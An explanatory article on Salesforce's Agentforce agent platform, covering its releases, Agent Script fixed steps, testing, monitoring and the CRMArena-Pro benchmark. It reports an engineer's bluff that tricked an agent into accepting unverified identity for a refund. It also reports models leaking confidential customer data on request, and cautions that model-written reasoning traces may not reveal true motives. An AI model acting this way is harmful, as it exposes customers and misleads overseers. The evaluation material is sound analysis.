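# Salesforce's Agentforce platform: its releases, controls, testing and monitoring since 2024

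## What Agentforce is and what each release added

Agentforce is a platform from the American software company Salesforce for building AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, instead of only replying with text. Businesses use these agents to answer customers, help employees, and do work inside the systems that hold company records.

Salesforce's main business is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a shared database of a company's dealings with its customers. The database holds contact details, past orders, open complaints and enquiries (which Salesforce calls cases), possible sales (leads and opportunities), and the emails and call notes that belong to each. Staff work on these records through applications for sales, service, marketing and commerce. Salesforce also owns two companies that recur in Agentforce's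 history: Slack, a workplace messaging service, and MuleSoft, which connects separate software systems. Agentforce's main selling point is that its agents can use the records, permissions and automations that a Salesforce customer already has.

### One request, step by step

When Salesforce (2024) put Agentforce on general sale, it described the platform for AI agents as going "beyond chatbots and copilots". Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her order is late and she wants her money back. A scripted chatbot would match her words to a branch of a prepared dialogue and perhaps return a tracking link. A copilot would draft an apology for a service representative, who would then look up the order and decide about the refund. An agent can look up the order and issue the refund itself.

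Agentforce's Atlas Reasoning Engine interprets the message and selects a topic, which is a category of job an agent may handle, with its own instructions and permitted actions. Salesforce's ready-made service agent came with topics including order inquiries and delivery issues, and the late parcel belongs under delivery issues. The shop's staff write the instructions in ordinary language. They might tell the agent to ask for the order number first and to offer a refund only when a parcel is more than five days late.

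The agent then needs the order's status, which is a field in a database record, and the refund policy, which is probably in a document. Data Cloud (now Data 360), Salesforce's store for a company's combined data, holds both kinds of information. For documents, a search finds the passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can answer from the shop's own policy. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

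The agent then carries out the request by calling actions, which are operations such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Companies can build actions from their existing Flows (procedures laid out in Salesforce's visual editor), programs in Salesforce's Apex language, or APIs (interfaces through which one piece of software calls another). The shop's refund could run through an existing Flow or through the PayPal connection that Salesforce (2025) announced with Agentforce 3. If the agent cannot resolve the request, it passes the conversation and its history to a human representative.

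Trust becomes a practical question at the refund step, because an error there moves money. The five-day rule could go either in the topic's instructions, where the model has to interpret it each time, or inside the refund Flow, where ordinary program logic checks it.

Salesforce renamed agent topics "subagents" in April 2026 without changing how they work, according to its *Agent Script Reference*. Kharrat and van Leuken, two Agentforce product directors, give the same date in their guide to controlling agents and add that the Topic Selector became the Agent Router. Both sources warn readers to expect a mix of old and new terms. The new name can mislead, because a subagent in this sense is still a set of instructions and actions inside one agent. Salesforce's *How to Set Up a Super Agent with Connected Subagents* explains that when a company puts too many of them in one agent, they compete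 for the same requests and the reasoning engine makes surprising choices.

### The releases and whether their dates held

Salesforce often announces a release before all its parts are ready. A feature reaches general availability when all eligible customers can use it, not when it is announced or enters a pilot or beta test. The table compares the promised dates with the evidence for what happened.

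| Release | Announced | Promised general availability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | 12 September 2024 | October 2024 launch | Available 29 October 2024 |
| Testing Center | 20 November 2024 | Early December 2024 | An analyst described it as launched on 10 December |
| Agentforce 2.0 | 17 December 2024 | February 2025, some parts earlier | Appears in the Spring '25 release notes |
| Agentforce 2dx | 5 March 2025 | April 2025, some parts at once | Several parts available on 5 March; April date unconfirmed |
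| Agentforce 3 | 23 June 2025 | Same day; Command Center in August | Core available that day; August date unconfirmed |
| Agentforce 360 | 13 October 2025 | Same day | New builder in beta until early 2026 |

Salesforce (2024) unveiled Agentforce on 12 September 2024 and made it generally available on 29 October. Customers got the service agent and Agent Builder, a tool for defining topics, writing instructions and assembling actions. Three weeks later Salesforce (2024) announced Testing Center, which runs many generated test requests against an agent before it goes live. Testing Center was then in a closed pilot, with general availability planned for early December. Kirkpatrick (2024) wrote in *Redefining AI Agent Lifecycle Management with Agentforce Testing Center* on 10 December that Salesforce had launched it. This is consistent with the planned release but doesn't confirm it, since "launched"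 could also refer to the November announcement.

Agentforce 2.0 let customers give agents more kinds of work without building everything from scratch. It added a library of prebuilt skills, or tasks an agent can perform (Salesforce, 2024). The sales development skill let an agent pursue potential buyers according to the customer's rules, and the sales coaching skill let it join prospecting calls and give the salesperson feedback. Prices for both started at $2 per conversation. Partner companies could add skills through Salesforce's app marketplace.

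Employees could now also use agents in Slack by mentioning them in a channel or a direct message, and agents could post messages and draw on past conversations. With MuleSoft, developers could add descriptions to an API so that Agentforce could use it as an action, which let agents work with systems outside Salesforce. Agent Builder could generate an agent from a plain-language request such as "Onboard New Product Managers" by writing topics and instructions and choosing from the skills and actions already in the library.

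The two sales skills were available immediately. Slack and plain-language creation were due in January 2025, and the MuleSoft tools and improved reasoning in February. The notes for Spring '25, Salesforce's regular platform update of early 2025, include Agentforce 2.0, which supports the February date for the version as a whole. The evidence is firmer for the MuleSoft tools, which Salesforce listed as available when it presented them again as part of 2dx on 5 March, so they were at most a few days late.

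The main addition in 2dx was agents that start on an event instead of a user's message. In examples from Salesforce (2025), a new order in a company's planning system could start an agent. So could a sales opportunity that reaches a certain stage, and the agent would then work out the next steps and send emails or request approvals. An agent could also check whether loan application documents contain the required information. The shop with the late parcel could use this to act when the delivery date passes, before the customer complains. Salesforce advertised these agents as working "without constant human oversight". With no customer in the conversation, nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding as it happens.

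It is unclear how new this was. Salesforce had already written in October 2024 that changes in data, business rules or calls from other systems could trigger agents. But a news report on the March release, *Salesforce launches major update to digital labor platform*, described earlier agents as starting from chat interfaces and needing specific directions from people. 2dx probably supplied general tools for triggering agents in ways that Salesforce had already advertised as part of the platform. The API and the tools for starting agents from Flow and Apex were available immediately. Salesforce scheduled the full release for April 2025, but its later summary of the year gives only the March announcement date for 2dx.

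Agentforce 3, in June 2025, focused on running agents after launch. Its lead product was Command Center, for monitoring agents, and it also added support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Salesforce added more than 100 prebuilt industry-specific actions, doubling the total to over 200, and let agents use web search as a source. Much of this was available immediately, but Salesforce listed Command Center among products "to be released soon", with an August date. On 11 September, *Salesforce Teases a New Agentforce Builder, Announces More Additions to the Platform* (Willing, 2025) reported a monitoring product under a different name, Agentforce Observability, as a new addition, so it is unclear how much of Command Center customers had in August.

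In *Welcome to the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), Salesforce declared Agentforce 360 generally available on 13 October 2025, with further features to follow in pilot and beta. Two of the listed innovations were still unfinished. Agent Script, a new language for combining fixed steps with a model's reasoning, was not due to enter beta testing until November, according to Storyboard18's *Salesforce launches upgraded Agentforce 360 platform with AI agent scripting, Slack integration*. The new Agentforce Builder took longer. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* dates the new building experience to December 2025 and now treats the older builder as a legacy product. Salesforce's monthly feature lists for partner firms showed the new builder still in beta in January 2026 and generally available in February, about four months after the launch.

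A single version of Agentforce can include finished products, trials and plans, so a buyer has to check each feature's availability date. In its announcements, Salesforce advises customers to base purchases on what is currently available.

### The product names of 2026

Most of the 2026 announcements concern where people and outside software can reach Salesforce. In April, at its developer conference, the company presented Headless 360, which opened every layer of the platform to other programs. "Headless" software works without its own screens. According to PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers*, co-founder Parker Harris asked publicly why anyone would log into Salesforce again. In May, the company introduced Agentforce Coworker, an assistant built into the search functions of Salesforce applications and into services such as Slack and Microsoft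 Teams. Chief executive Marc Benioff suggested that it essentially replaces Salesforce's existing search, according to Mitchell (2026), *Salesforce Introduces Agenforce Coworker to "Replace" Salesforce Search*.

On 26 August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Its product, Salesforce in Claude, is a plugin with 37 prebuilt sales skills, such as preparing for a meeting or reviewing the state of a deal. It also lets salespeople update Salesforce records from within Claude. Actions still pass through Salesforce, so the company's business rules apply. Under the partnership, Claude is also available as a reasoning model inside Agentforce. The plugin started with selected pilot customers, and Salesforce's *Claudeforce* page listed an open beta for September 2026.

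Salesforce formally unveiled AIforce on 15 September at Dreamforce, its annual conference, but had already named it in the Claudeforce announcement as the technology beneath the plugin. AIforce makes Salesforce data, workflows and permissions usable from other AI tools. Claudeforce, its Slack equivalent Slackforce, and Agentforce Coworker are packaged ways of using AIforce (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce announces AIforce, unlocking the power of its platform using composable agents*). An employee of the shop could ask about the late parcel in Claude or Slack and update the order there without opening Salesforce.

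At the same conference Salesforce presented seven agents built for particular jobs. Tredger (2026), in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*, lists them:

- Casey, for customer help
- Paige, for employees' IT and personnel questions
- Carter, for shoppers
- Marshall, for supply chains
- Piper, for incoming sales enquiries
- Fin, for customer service
- Hunter, for outbound sales

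Casey, Paige, Carter and Marshall were generally available that week. Hunter was in a pilot and was expected to become available in November 2026. Fin came from an acquisition that Salesforce had completed days earlier. These are whole agents that a customer connects to its own data and processes, whereas the 2.0 library offered skills to add to an agent.

Agentforce remains a distinct product. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes AIforce as joining three existing layers, including Agentforce, the layer for developing agents. Salesforce was also still adding to Agentforce, where it was piloting a new reasoning model called Koa. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* defines Agentforce as the company's platform for building AI agents. Since October 2025, however, Salesforce has also used the name for business applications, such as Agentforce Sales and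 Agentforce Service, and its partner page calls Agentforce an "AI application". A customer who claims to use Agentforce may therefore mean the platform, one of these applications or a ready-made agent.

### From a "limitless workforce" to fixed rules

Salesforce marketed the first versions of Agentforce on how much work they could do. Benioff spoke of "limitless workforces" at the October 2024 release, and the company reported that customers at that year's Dreamforce had learned that "if you can describe it, Agentforce can do it". Adam Evans, who ran the AI platform, used the phrase "limitless workforce" again in November to introduce a testing tool, and it appeared in the opening lines of the 2.0 announcement in December.

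Six months later, Salesforce named "visibility and control" as the biggest obstacles to using agents widely, and wrote that "teams can't see what agents are doing". This seems inconsistent with its November 2024 announcement of Testing Center, which had promised "complete monitoring of usage and feedback". Salesforce said it had learned from thousands of deployments, which is plausible, but it was also selling a monitoring product to address the problem.

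With Agentforce 360, Salesforce shifted its emphasis to predictability through what it calls hybrid reasoning, which combines fixed workflows with the flexibility of a language model. Its October 2025 summary also recast the 2.0 release in these terms, crediting it with "more predictable, grounded results", whereas the original announcement had described a limitless workforce. By August 2026 Benioff was saying, "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason." A language model is probabilistic because the same request can produce different answers, while a deterministic step always gives the same result for the same input. The shop needs that consistency when it decides whether a parcel is late enough for a refund.

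## How Agentforce combines language models with fixed rules

Until late 2025, a language model made almost every decision inside an Agentforce agent, including the order of the steps. Salesforce has since let companies write many of those decisions as ordinary program logic. The model still makes them wherever a company has not fixed the steps in advance.

### The reasoning loop

The Atlas Reasoning Engine follows a pattern called ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model reasons about a problem, takes an action, observes the result and repeats until the task is complete. In Agentforce, according to Kharrat and van Leuken, the loop runs roughly as follows:

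1. The model receives the customer's message, the conversation so far, and the name and description of every topic. It picks the one topic that fits best. A hidden "off topic" category catches requests that fit none of them.
2. The model then receives that topic's instructions and a description of each of its actions. It can call an action, ask the customer for more information, or reply.
3. If the model calls an action, Agentforce runs it. The action might retrieve an order or a passage from a policy document.
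4. The model compares the result with the customer's request. If something is missing, it chooses another step.
5. Before sending a reply, Atlas checks that the answer rests on information from the actions or instructions and stays within the topic.

The loop lets an agent handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. In one of Kharrat and van Leuken's examples, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch. The agent looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two watches, and asks which one the customer means.

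The model can make a mistake at each choice. It picks a topic using only names and descriptions, so two similar descriptions can send a request to the wrong topic. Kharrat and van Leuken therefore advise having no more than about ten topics in an agent and ten actions in a topic. The model can also get the order of steps wrong, because it receives a topic's instructions as a group with no set order. If one instruction is to check an interviewer's calendar and a separate one begins with "then", the model cannot determine what "then" refers to. The final check on the reply helps, but it also calls a language model, according to Salesforce's guide to hybrid reasoning for software architects.

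With Agentforce 2.0, Salesforce concentrated on improving the answers. *How an Advanced Reasoning Engine Is Powering the Next Generation of AI Agents* (Salesforce, 2024) contrasts two questions. "What's my portfolio status?" needs only basic reasoning, because the answer is already in the customer's records. A customer who asks for the right way to invest for a child's college fund, given their income and attitude to risk, needs enhanced reasoning, because no single record holds the answer. Atlas first refines the question, then retrieves relevant data and metadata (information describing the data). It ranks the passages it finds and composes the answer from the relevant ones.

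In *Inside the Brain of Agentforce*, Nyberg and Mui of Salesforce wrote that early pilots of this approach doubled the relevance of responses and raised accuracy by 33% compared with competitors' products and systems that customers had built themselves. The 33% figure is hard to interpret because they gave no starting accuracy. It could describe a rise from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

### Fixed steps in Agent Script

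Better retrieval does not make an agent follow a procedure. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Phil Mui, who leads Agentforce's software engineering, describes a test from early 2025. An engineer playing a customer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to issue a refund. The engineer had used no special technique to get past its safeguards. Verification depended on the model's interpretation of what the customer typed, and the phrase sounded enough like verification.

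Agent Script lets a company take such checks away from the model. Winkelmeyer (2025) explains in *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* that Salesforce's software compiles the script into an Agent Graph, a map of tasks and the permitted moves between them, which Atlas then works through. A script can contain conditions, which run a step only when something is true; variables, which store facts such as an order number; and set transitions, which move the conversation to a named topic. Atlas calls the model for instructions written in ordinary language and runs everything else as program code.

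The shop's refund for a late parcel shows the difference. Written as instructions to a model, the task might read:

> Ask for the order number and confirm the customer's identity. Look up the order. If the parcel is more than five days late, offer a refund. Never issue a refund before checking the delivery date.

A model would probably follow this most of the time. But it has to remember the identity check, count the days correctly, and hold to the rule when a customer argues. With fixed steps for the checks and the payment, the same task becomes:

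1. The model asks for the order number and email address.
2. Fixed logic looks up the order and compares the address with the one on record.
3. If they match, fixed logic counts the days since the promised delivery date and marks the order as eligible when there are more than five.
4. Fixed logic makes the refund action available to the model only if the order is eligible.
5. The model explains the result and, if a refund is possible, asks whether the customer wants it.
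6. If the customer accepts, the model calls the refund action. Fixed logic takes the amount from the order record, pays it, and marks the order as refunded.

The fourth step gives the most protection. Salesforce's guide uses the same method for a bank transfer. The transfer action is not on the model's list of tools until the script has checked the account details, amount, transfer limit and balance. The model cannot call an action that is not on its list, however persuasive the customer is. The amount and account numbers also come from stored variables, so the model does not have to reconstruct them from the conversation.

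The model still judges whether the customer is complaining about a late parcel, which number in her message is the order number, and whether "I suppose so" means yes. It also chooses the wording of its replies and whether to call the refund action once that action is available. A developer could remove the choice about the refund by having the script make the payment. Mui recommends asking how much subjective judgement to allow in each step. An identity check should allow none, but a friendly request for an order number can allow a lot.

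Writing an agent in Agent Script does not by itself make it predictable. Winkelmeyer's own example, a weather forecasting topic, leaves most of its instructions as text for the model to interpret, including one to always state how confident the forecast is. Its transitions to other topics are also optional for the model unless a developer makes them requirements. In a Salesforce example about a fictional food delivery company, the agent can move to the order management topic only if the customer has passed an identity check.

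Fixed steps can also misfire. Salesforce's guide for architects warns about several cases, which would affect the refund as follows:

- Code that runs before the model's turn runs again after every action and every new message. A payment in that part of the script could go out twice.
- Code that should run after the model's turn does not run if the agent shows an action's output directly to the customer. The script might then never mark the order as refunded.
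- An action stays available after the model has used it, unless the script withdraws it. The model could call the refund action again and again.
- If the model itself sets the variable that unlocks the refund, the lock is only as reliable as the model.

A developer can reproduce and fix these faults, which is difficult when a model behaves differently on each run. Fixed steps also save time and money. Under the older design, even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to a model, and a task with several steps needed five or more.

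### How much reliability fixed steps add

Companies care about how many decisions they leave to a model because each one adds a chance of failure. In a hypothetical example, a task has eight steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If six of the steps become deterministic and never fail, the chance depends only on the other two and rises to 0.95², or about 90%.

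The 66% estimate may be too pessimistic. It treats the steps as independent, but they rarely are. A confusing message may cause several errors in one conversation, so the same number of errors affects fewer conversations. In the extreme case, all eight steps would fail together in 5% of conversations and succeed together in the other 95%. The estimate also ignores that the agent may notice an error and try again.

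A deterministic step gives the same result every time, but the result can be wrong. If the shop's staff type 50 days instead of five, the check will run as written and refuse almost every valid claim. A wrong rule affects every customer until somebody notices, whereas a model that misreads a rule would make scattered mistakes. Fixed steps also depend on what the model passes to them, so if the model picks out the wrong order number, the script may check the wrong order.

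Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, reports that Benioff put the accuracy of Salesforce's agents at around 93% in 2025. Morgan contrasts this with Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows only a few defects per million. The 93% figure is vague because its meaning depends on what Salesforce counted. If it refers to whole conversations, about seven in every hundred contain an error, but if it refers to single steps, a task with eight independent steps would succeed only about 56% of the time.

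Even the improved figure in the illustration would not satisfy Salesforce. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan that "90% consistency is not okay" in industries such as financial services or healthcare. It therefore matters which steps a company leaves to the model. An awkward sentence in the reply harms the shop much less than a refund to the wrong person.

### Passing work between agents

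A company can also divide a job among several topics or agents, which Salesforce calls multi-agent orchestration. The simplest handoff is between topics inside one agent. In the older design, the model chose a topic again with every new message, so an unrelated remark could interrupt the task. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent that is helping a visitor fill in an inquiry form and loses track of the form when the visitor asks about the weather in Austin. Agent Graph stores the main goal and the current position in the process, so the agent can answer the question and return to the form.

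Mui describes two ways for agents to work together. In a handoff, one agent passes the whole conversation to another. For example, an agent that verifies customers may hand the conversation to a billing agent. In delegation, a coordinating agent gives parts of a request to specialists and combines their answers. If a user asks what the capital of France is and how many people live there, the graph ensures that the coordinator obtains "Paris" before asking a second agent for the city's population.

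Mui reported in July 2026 that Salesforce chooses where to send a request using smaller models, with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that many of these decisions take about 50 milliseconds. Mui calls the specialists both "agents" and "subagents". Salesforce now also uses "subagent" to mean a topic, so a "multi-agent" system may be just one Agentforce agent with several topics.

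The Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, which Google introduced in 2025, gives agents from different companies a common language for handing work to each other. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents can then send it tasks and receive results. The shop's agent could ask a courier's agent to find the late parcel. MuleSoft says its Agent Broker can coordinate A2A agents through a version of Agent Script. The shop's script would control when its agent contacts the courier's agent and what it does with the answer, but not how the courier's agent finds that answer.

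Much of this was still a plan or a trial in 2025:

| How work passes on | Status in 2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Between topics, with the model choosing | Available | Available |
| Between topics, with set transitions | Pilot in October; beta planned for November | Generally available in February |
| Between agents, through Agent Graph | Announced in October, with release planned by the end of the year | Mui describes it as part of the product in July |
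| To outside agents, through A2A | Unclear how much customers could use | Supported in MuleSoft's Agent Broker |

According to Constellation Research's *Salesforce makes its Agentforce 360 case to be your AI agent platform*, Salesforce was already arguing at the October 2025 launch that companies should use its platform to coordinate other vendors' agents as well as its own. This shows what Salesforce was aiming for, but not which coordination features customers could use then.

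### Goals that last for weeks

In September 2026, Salesforce announced software for running agents that pursue a goal over days or weeks. Gibson (2026), in *Salesforce expands Agentforce with portfolio of AI agents*, describes its three parts. Memory keeps the agent's context and progress between sessions. "Durable execution" keeps a plan running and lets the agent resume or change course. "Dynamic steering" adjusts the agent's behaviour in response to user feedback.

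Hunter, the outbound sales agent, is the first to use it. A salesperson might ask Hunter to rescue at-risk deals before the end of the quarter. Hunter would turn the request into a measurable goal, draw up a plan, and work out which steps need the salesperson's approval. It would then revise the plan as new information arrived.

This gives the model much more to decide than in the refund example. The model helps choose the tasks themselves, and a long plan has many more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, a 40-step plan would run without a mistake only about 13% of the time. That matters less if the agent can find and correct its mistakes, but it cannot take back an email it has already sent to a customer.

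Approval rules are therefore important, but Salesforce did not explain in its announcement how a company sets approval thresholds or what happens when a record changes in a way that conflicts with a plan already under way (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). Hunter was still in a pilot in mid-October, according to Rijo (2026, *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract*).

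### The December 2025 dispute

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives' trust in large language models had declined. After a year of promoting Agentforce as a way to automate work with these models, executives were telling customers that it sometimes works better when it relies less on the models. The article quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes her as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", while Morgan's version has "trust" for "confidence". According to The Decoder, she cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore some instructions.

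According to other accounts of the article, models began to drop instructions when given more than about eight, and agents at Vivint sometimes failed to send customer surveys. Neither claim appears in The Decoder's summary. Salesforce had presented Vivint, a smart-home company with over two million customers, as an Agentforce success in *Agentforce Brings Vivint Customer Service Teams 24/7 Support* (2024).

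Salesforce denied that it was retreating from language models. Thattai told Morgan that "the LLM alone is not sufficient" and that the company had said so from the start. In his account, a useful agent also needs access to company data, reliable execution of procedures, and monitoring tools. He therefore presented fixed rules as an advance, because they let companies use agents for work that demands precision. He gave the example of the recruitment firm Adecco, where a model talks with job candidates while their assessment follows set steps.

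This reply is partly right. Salesforce did not hide a change of direction, since Mui had written publicly two months before the article that "LLM reasoning alone cannot carry enterprise load" and had described how agents drift from their goals. In December 2024, Mui had already described Atlas as combining models with data, business logic and workflows.

According to Salesforce's own guide, the model made every decision in the previous version of Agentforce, and nothing guaranteed the order of steps in a procedure. Yet in 2024 the company had marketed Atlas as a departure from AI assistants with "unpredictable replies". Customers who needed a guaranteed sequence had to wait for Agent Script.

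The evidence against the models is also limited. Parulekar's remark shows that some executives became less confident in them, but not how often agents fail. The Vivint claim concerns one customer and includes no failure rate. Sending a survey after each conversation requires no judgement, so the problem may have come as much from giving that task to a model instead of a program as from a poor model. Vivint has remained a customer, and a more recent Salesforce page describes its agents as handling payments, appointments and troubleshooting through the same automations that Vivint's staff use.

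The limit of about eight instructions fits Salesforce's published advice. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend five to ten instructions per topic, depending on how complex the instructions are and whether they conflict. They base this on how language models generally behave, not on a test of Agentforce. Salesforce kept the range when it updated their guide in 2026, although the models have improved greatly since the dispute. Mui's July 2026 argument for fixed steps also opens with an older example, a failure from early 2025.

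Newer models can probably follow longer lists of instructions, which would make fixed steps less necessary for preventing missed instructions. Fixed steps would still be useful in regulated work, where a bank, for example, may have to prove that it followed the same procedure for every transfer. According to Salesforce's guide, "the agent decided" is not a defensible answer in a compliance review.

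## Testing agents before launch and monitoring them afterwards

A developer can check an agent's fixed steps by reading them, but the choices left to the language model are harder to check because nobody knows how the model will handle a message until it receives it. A company therefore has to test an agent on many messages before launch and keep monitoring it afterwards.

### Testing Center

Agent Builder already let a developer examine an agent's reasoning in a view called Plan Tracer. As Salesforce first described it, Testing Center does the checking in bulk:

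1. Staff describe in ordinary language what they want to test.
2. Testing Center generates hundreds of synthetic requests of the kind a customer might make.
3. It runs the requests in parallel and counts how often the agent picks the expected topic and action.
4. Staff rewrite the instructions behind the wrong choices and run the tests again.

The tests run in a sandbox, a copy of the company's Salesforce data and settings, so a trial refund changes a copied order rather than a real one. The sandbox doesn't copy other companies' systems, so if the shop pays refunds through an outside service, its staff must connect the sandbox to a test version of that service. They can also invite a small group of people to try the agent in the sandbox before the staff move it to the live system.

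An agent can pick the right topic and action and still give a wrong answer. For example, it could send "where's my stuff??" to delivery issues, look up the order correctly, and then misstate the refund policy. With Agentforce 3, Salesforce added two features that help test for such errors. "State injection" starts a test from a preset point in a conversation. The shop could run one test with a verified customer whose parcel is four days late and another with a parcel six days late, to check both sides of its five-day rule. "AI-driven evals" use a model to grade the results, which makes it practical to judge hundreds of replies.

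### What a passed test means

Suppose the shop runs 300 tests and the agent passes them all. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, so the agent could still fail in up to 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

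Most agents probably won't pass every test. According to Salesforce's *As AI Agent Usage Surges, Companies Need a Complete Observability Solution* (2025), building an agent that reliably delivers results "at 95% accuracy takes time and iteration". An agent with 95% accuracy would fail about 15 of the 300 tests. The shop could then conclude only that the true failure rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

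These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real traffic, which is doubtful for generated requests. Many may reword the same few situations. If 300 requests cover only 30 situations, and the agent treats every wording of a situation alike, a clean run counts as only 30 tests and the upper bound is nearly 10%. A model asked to imagine customers may also write clearer messages than real customers do, and could easily leave out people who combine two complaints, change their minds halfway through, or bluff like the engineer with the "very verified email". Staff can add real past conversations and awkward cases of their own. They also need fresh tests after each round of changes, since an agent adjusted until it passes one set may still fail on another.

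AI graders make mistakes too. If the grader misses a third of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean results rises from 1% to 1.5%. A grader can also reject good replies, leaving staff to look for faults that don't exist. The shop can estimate both kinds of error by having a person grade a sample of the same replies, including some that the grader passed.

### Monitoring a live agent

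Command Center collects measurements from running agents in one place. The measurements Salesforce listed are delays, error rates, costs, success rates and how often agents pass conversations to people, and it said the tool sends alerts when something unexpected happens. Contact centre supervisors can watch the agents' activity alongside that of human staff.

The dashboard draws on session traces. For each conversation, a trace records the customer's messages, the agent's replies, its reasoning steps, calls to the language model and results of safety checks. The traces use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, so a company can send them to monitoring products it already uses, such as Datadog or Splunk.

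The full product seems to have been released about three months after its planned date of August 2025. In October, Salesforce scheduled it, now called Agentforce Observability, for general availability in November, and it announced new observability tools that month. Agentforce Observability also labels conversations by what the customer wanted and how they felt, and scores the quality of individual moments. These labels are useful because the agent may have chosen the wrong topic.

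Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is late, mentions that an earlier one was late too, and gives both order numbers. The model picks the older order. The script looks it up, finds that the parcel arrived weeks ago, and keeps the refund action unavailable. The agent tells her that her parcel has been delivered, and she asks to speak to a person.

The error rate may not change, because every action ran as written. The escalation rate rises slightly, and the labels may group the customer's conversation with other refund requests from unhappy customers. One such case is unlikely to set off an alert. A supervisor who opens the trace can see that the agent chose the right topic and then looked up the wrong order, which explains the refusal. The trace is less reliable on why the model chose that order number, because the model wrote the reasoning steps and they may not show what drove the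 choice.

To prevent a repeat, the staff have to change the agent. They could add a fixed step that lists the customer's open orders and asks her to choose one. They could then recreate the conversation in Testing Center, with two orders in the preset state, and run that test on every later version. These changes would not recover a refund the agent had already paid to the wrong person.

Some failures don't show up. If a customer closes the chat in frustration, no escalation is recorded. Salesforce's example dashboard includes "deflected sessions", and customer service departments generally use "deflected" for contacts that never reach a human representative. By that definition, the abandoned chat could look like a success. Vivint's agents reportedly failed to send surveys, which would be just as hard to notice unless somebody counted them.

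### CRMArena-Pro

*CRMArena-Pro*, a test published by Salesforce researchers (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), measures how well language models do this kind of work. It uses two Salesforce systems filled with invented records, one for a company selling to businesses and one for a company selling to consumers. Each system has 100 queries for each of 19 tasks, such as sending a case to the right queue or finding an invalid product combination in a quote. Another 480 queries ask for confidential information, bringing the total to 4,280. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried the business system rated it realistic or highly realistic, and slightly fewer did so for the consumer system.

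The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each worked in a ReAct loop with two tools for searching the records. In single-turn tests, the model received the whole request at once. In multi-turn tests, another language model played a user who gave out the necessary information bit by bit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with these success rates in percent:

| Skill | Business, single-turn | Business, multi-turn | Consumer, single-turn | Consumer, multi-turn |
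|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a workflow | 83.0 | 54.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Checking policy | 41.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 25.8 |
| Finding answers in text | 34.7 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
| Querying the database | 57.6 | 38.3 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| Average | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |

From single-turn to multi-turn tests, the average fell by 19 points for the business system and 28 for the consumer system. The paper's summary gives a fall from about 58% to 35%, which compares the consumer system in single-turn tests with the business system in multi-turn tests. The researchers examined 20 failed conversations and found that in 9 of them the model had not obtained all the information it needed. Better models tended to ask more questions.

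The scoring method may explain some of the low scores. For tasks with free-text answers, the researchers measured how many words a reply shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply lost marks if it used different words. The researchers also found one error by the simulated users in 20 conversations and reported a 5% error rate, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be above 20%.

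The confidentiality results were worse. The queries asked for things like another customer's phone number or unpublished pricing, which the models should have refused to give. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time, partly because those instructions did not tell the models to keep anything secret. When the researchers added explicit confidentiality rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of the single-turn queries, but its success rate on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, refused most often, at 63%, but its refusal rate was only 48% in multi-turn conversations.

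CRMArena-Pro tested models in 2025, not Agentforce. Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* acknowledges this and presents the results as a reason to buy Agentforce, which adds company data, fixed logic and safeguards. The argument has some merit. In another article, Salesforce attributed some failures to queries with invalid syntax and to confusion over how the records were related. An Agentforce agent with a ready-made action for looking up orders would avoid many of these failures, because the model doesn't have to write the query. But Salesforce gave no score for Agentforce on the benchmark. Agentforce's Atlas engine also follows the ReAct pattern, in which a model decides what to do next, so Agentforce agents could also fail to ask for missing information.

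The scores are now old, and Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* doesn't update them, since it covers only the benchmark's predecessor and models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A newer, somewhat similar Salesforce test has 97 tasks. It uses multi-turn conversations with a simulated customer and checks both what the agent wrote and what it changed in the database. In *Salesforce Koa* (2026), the company reported that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91% of the tasks. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the rise from 35% to 91% doesn't measure progress exactly, but models have plainly become much better at this work.

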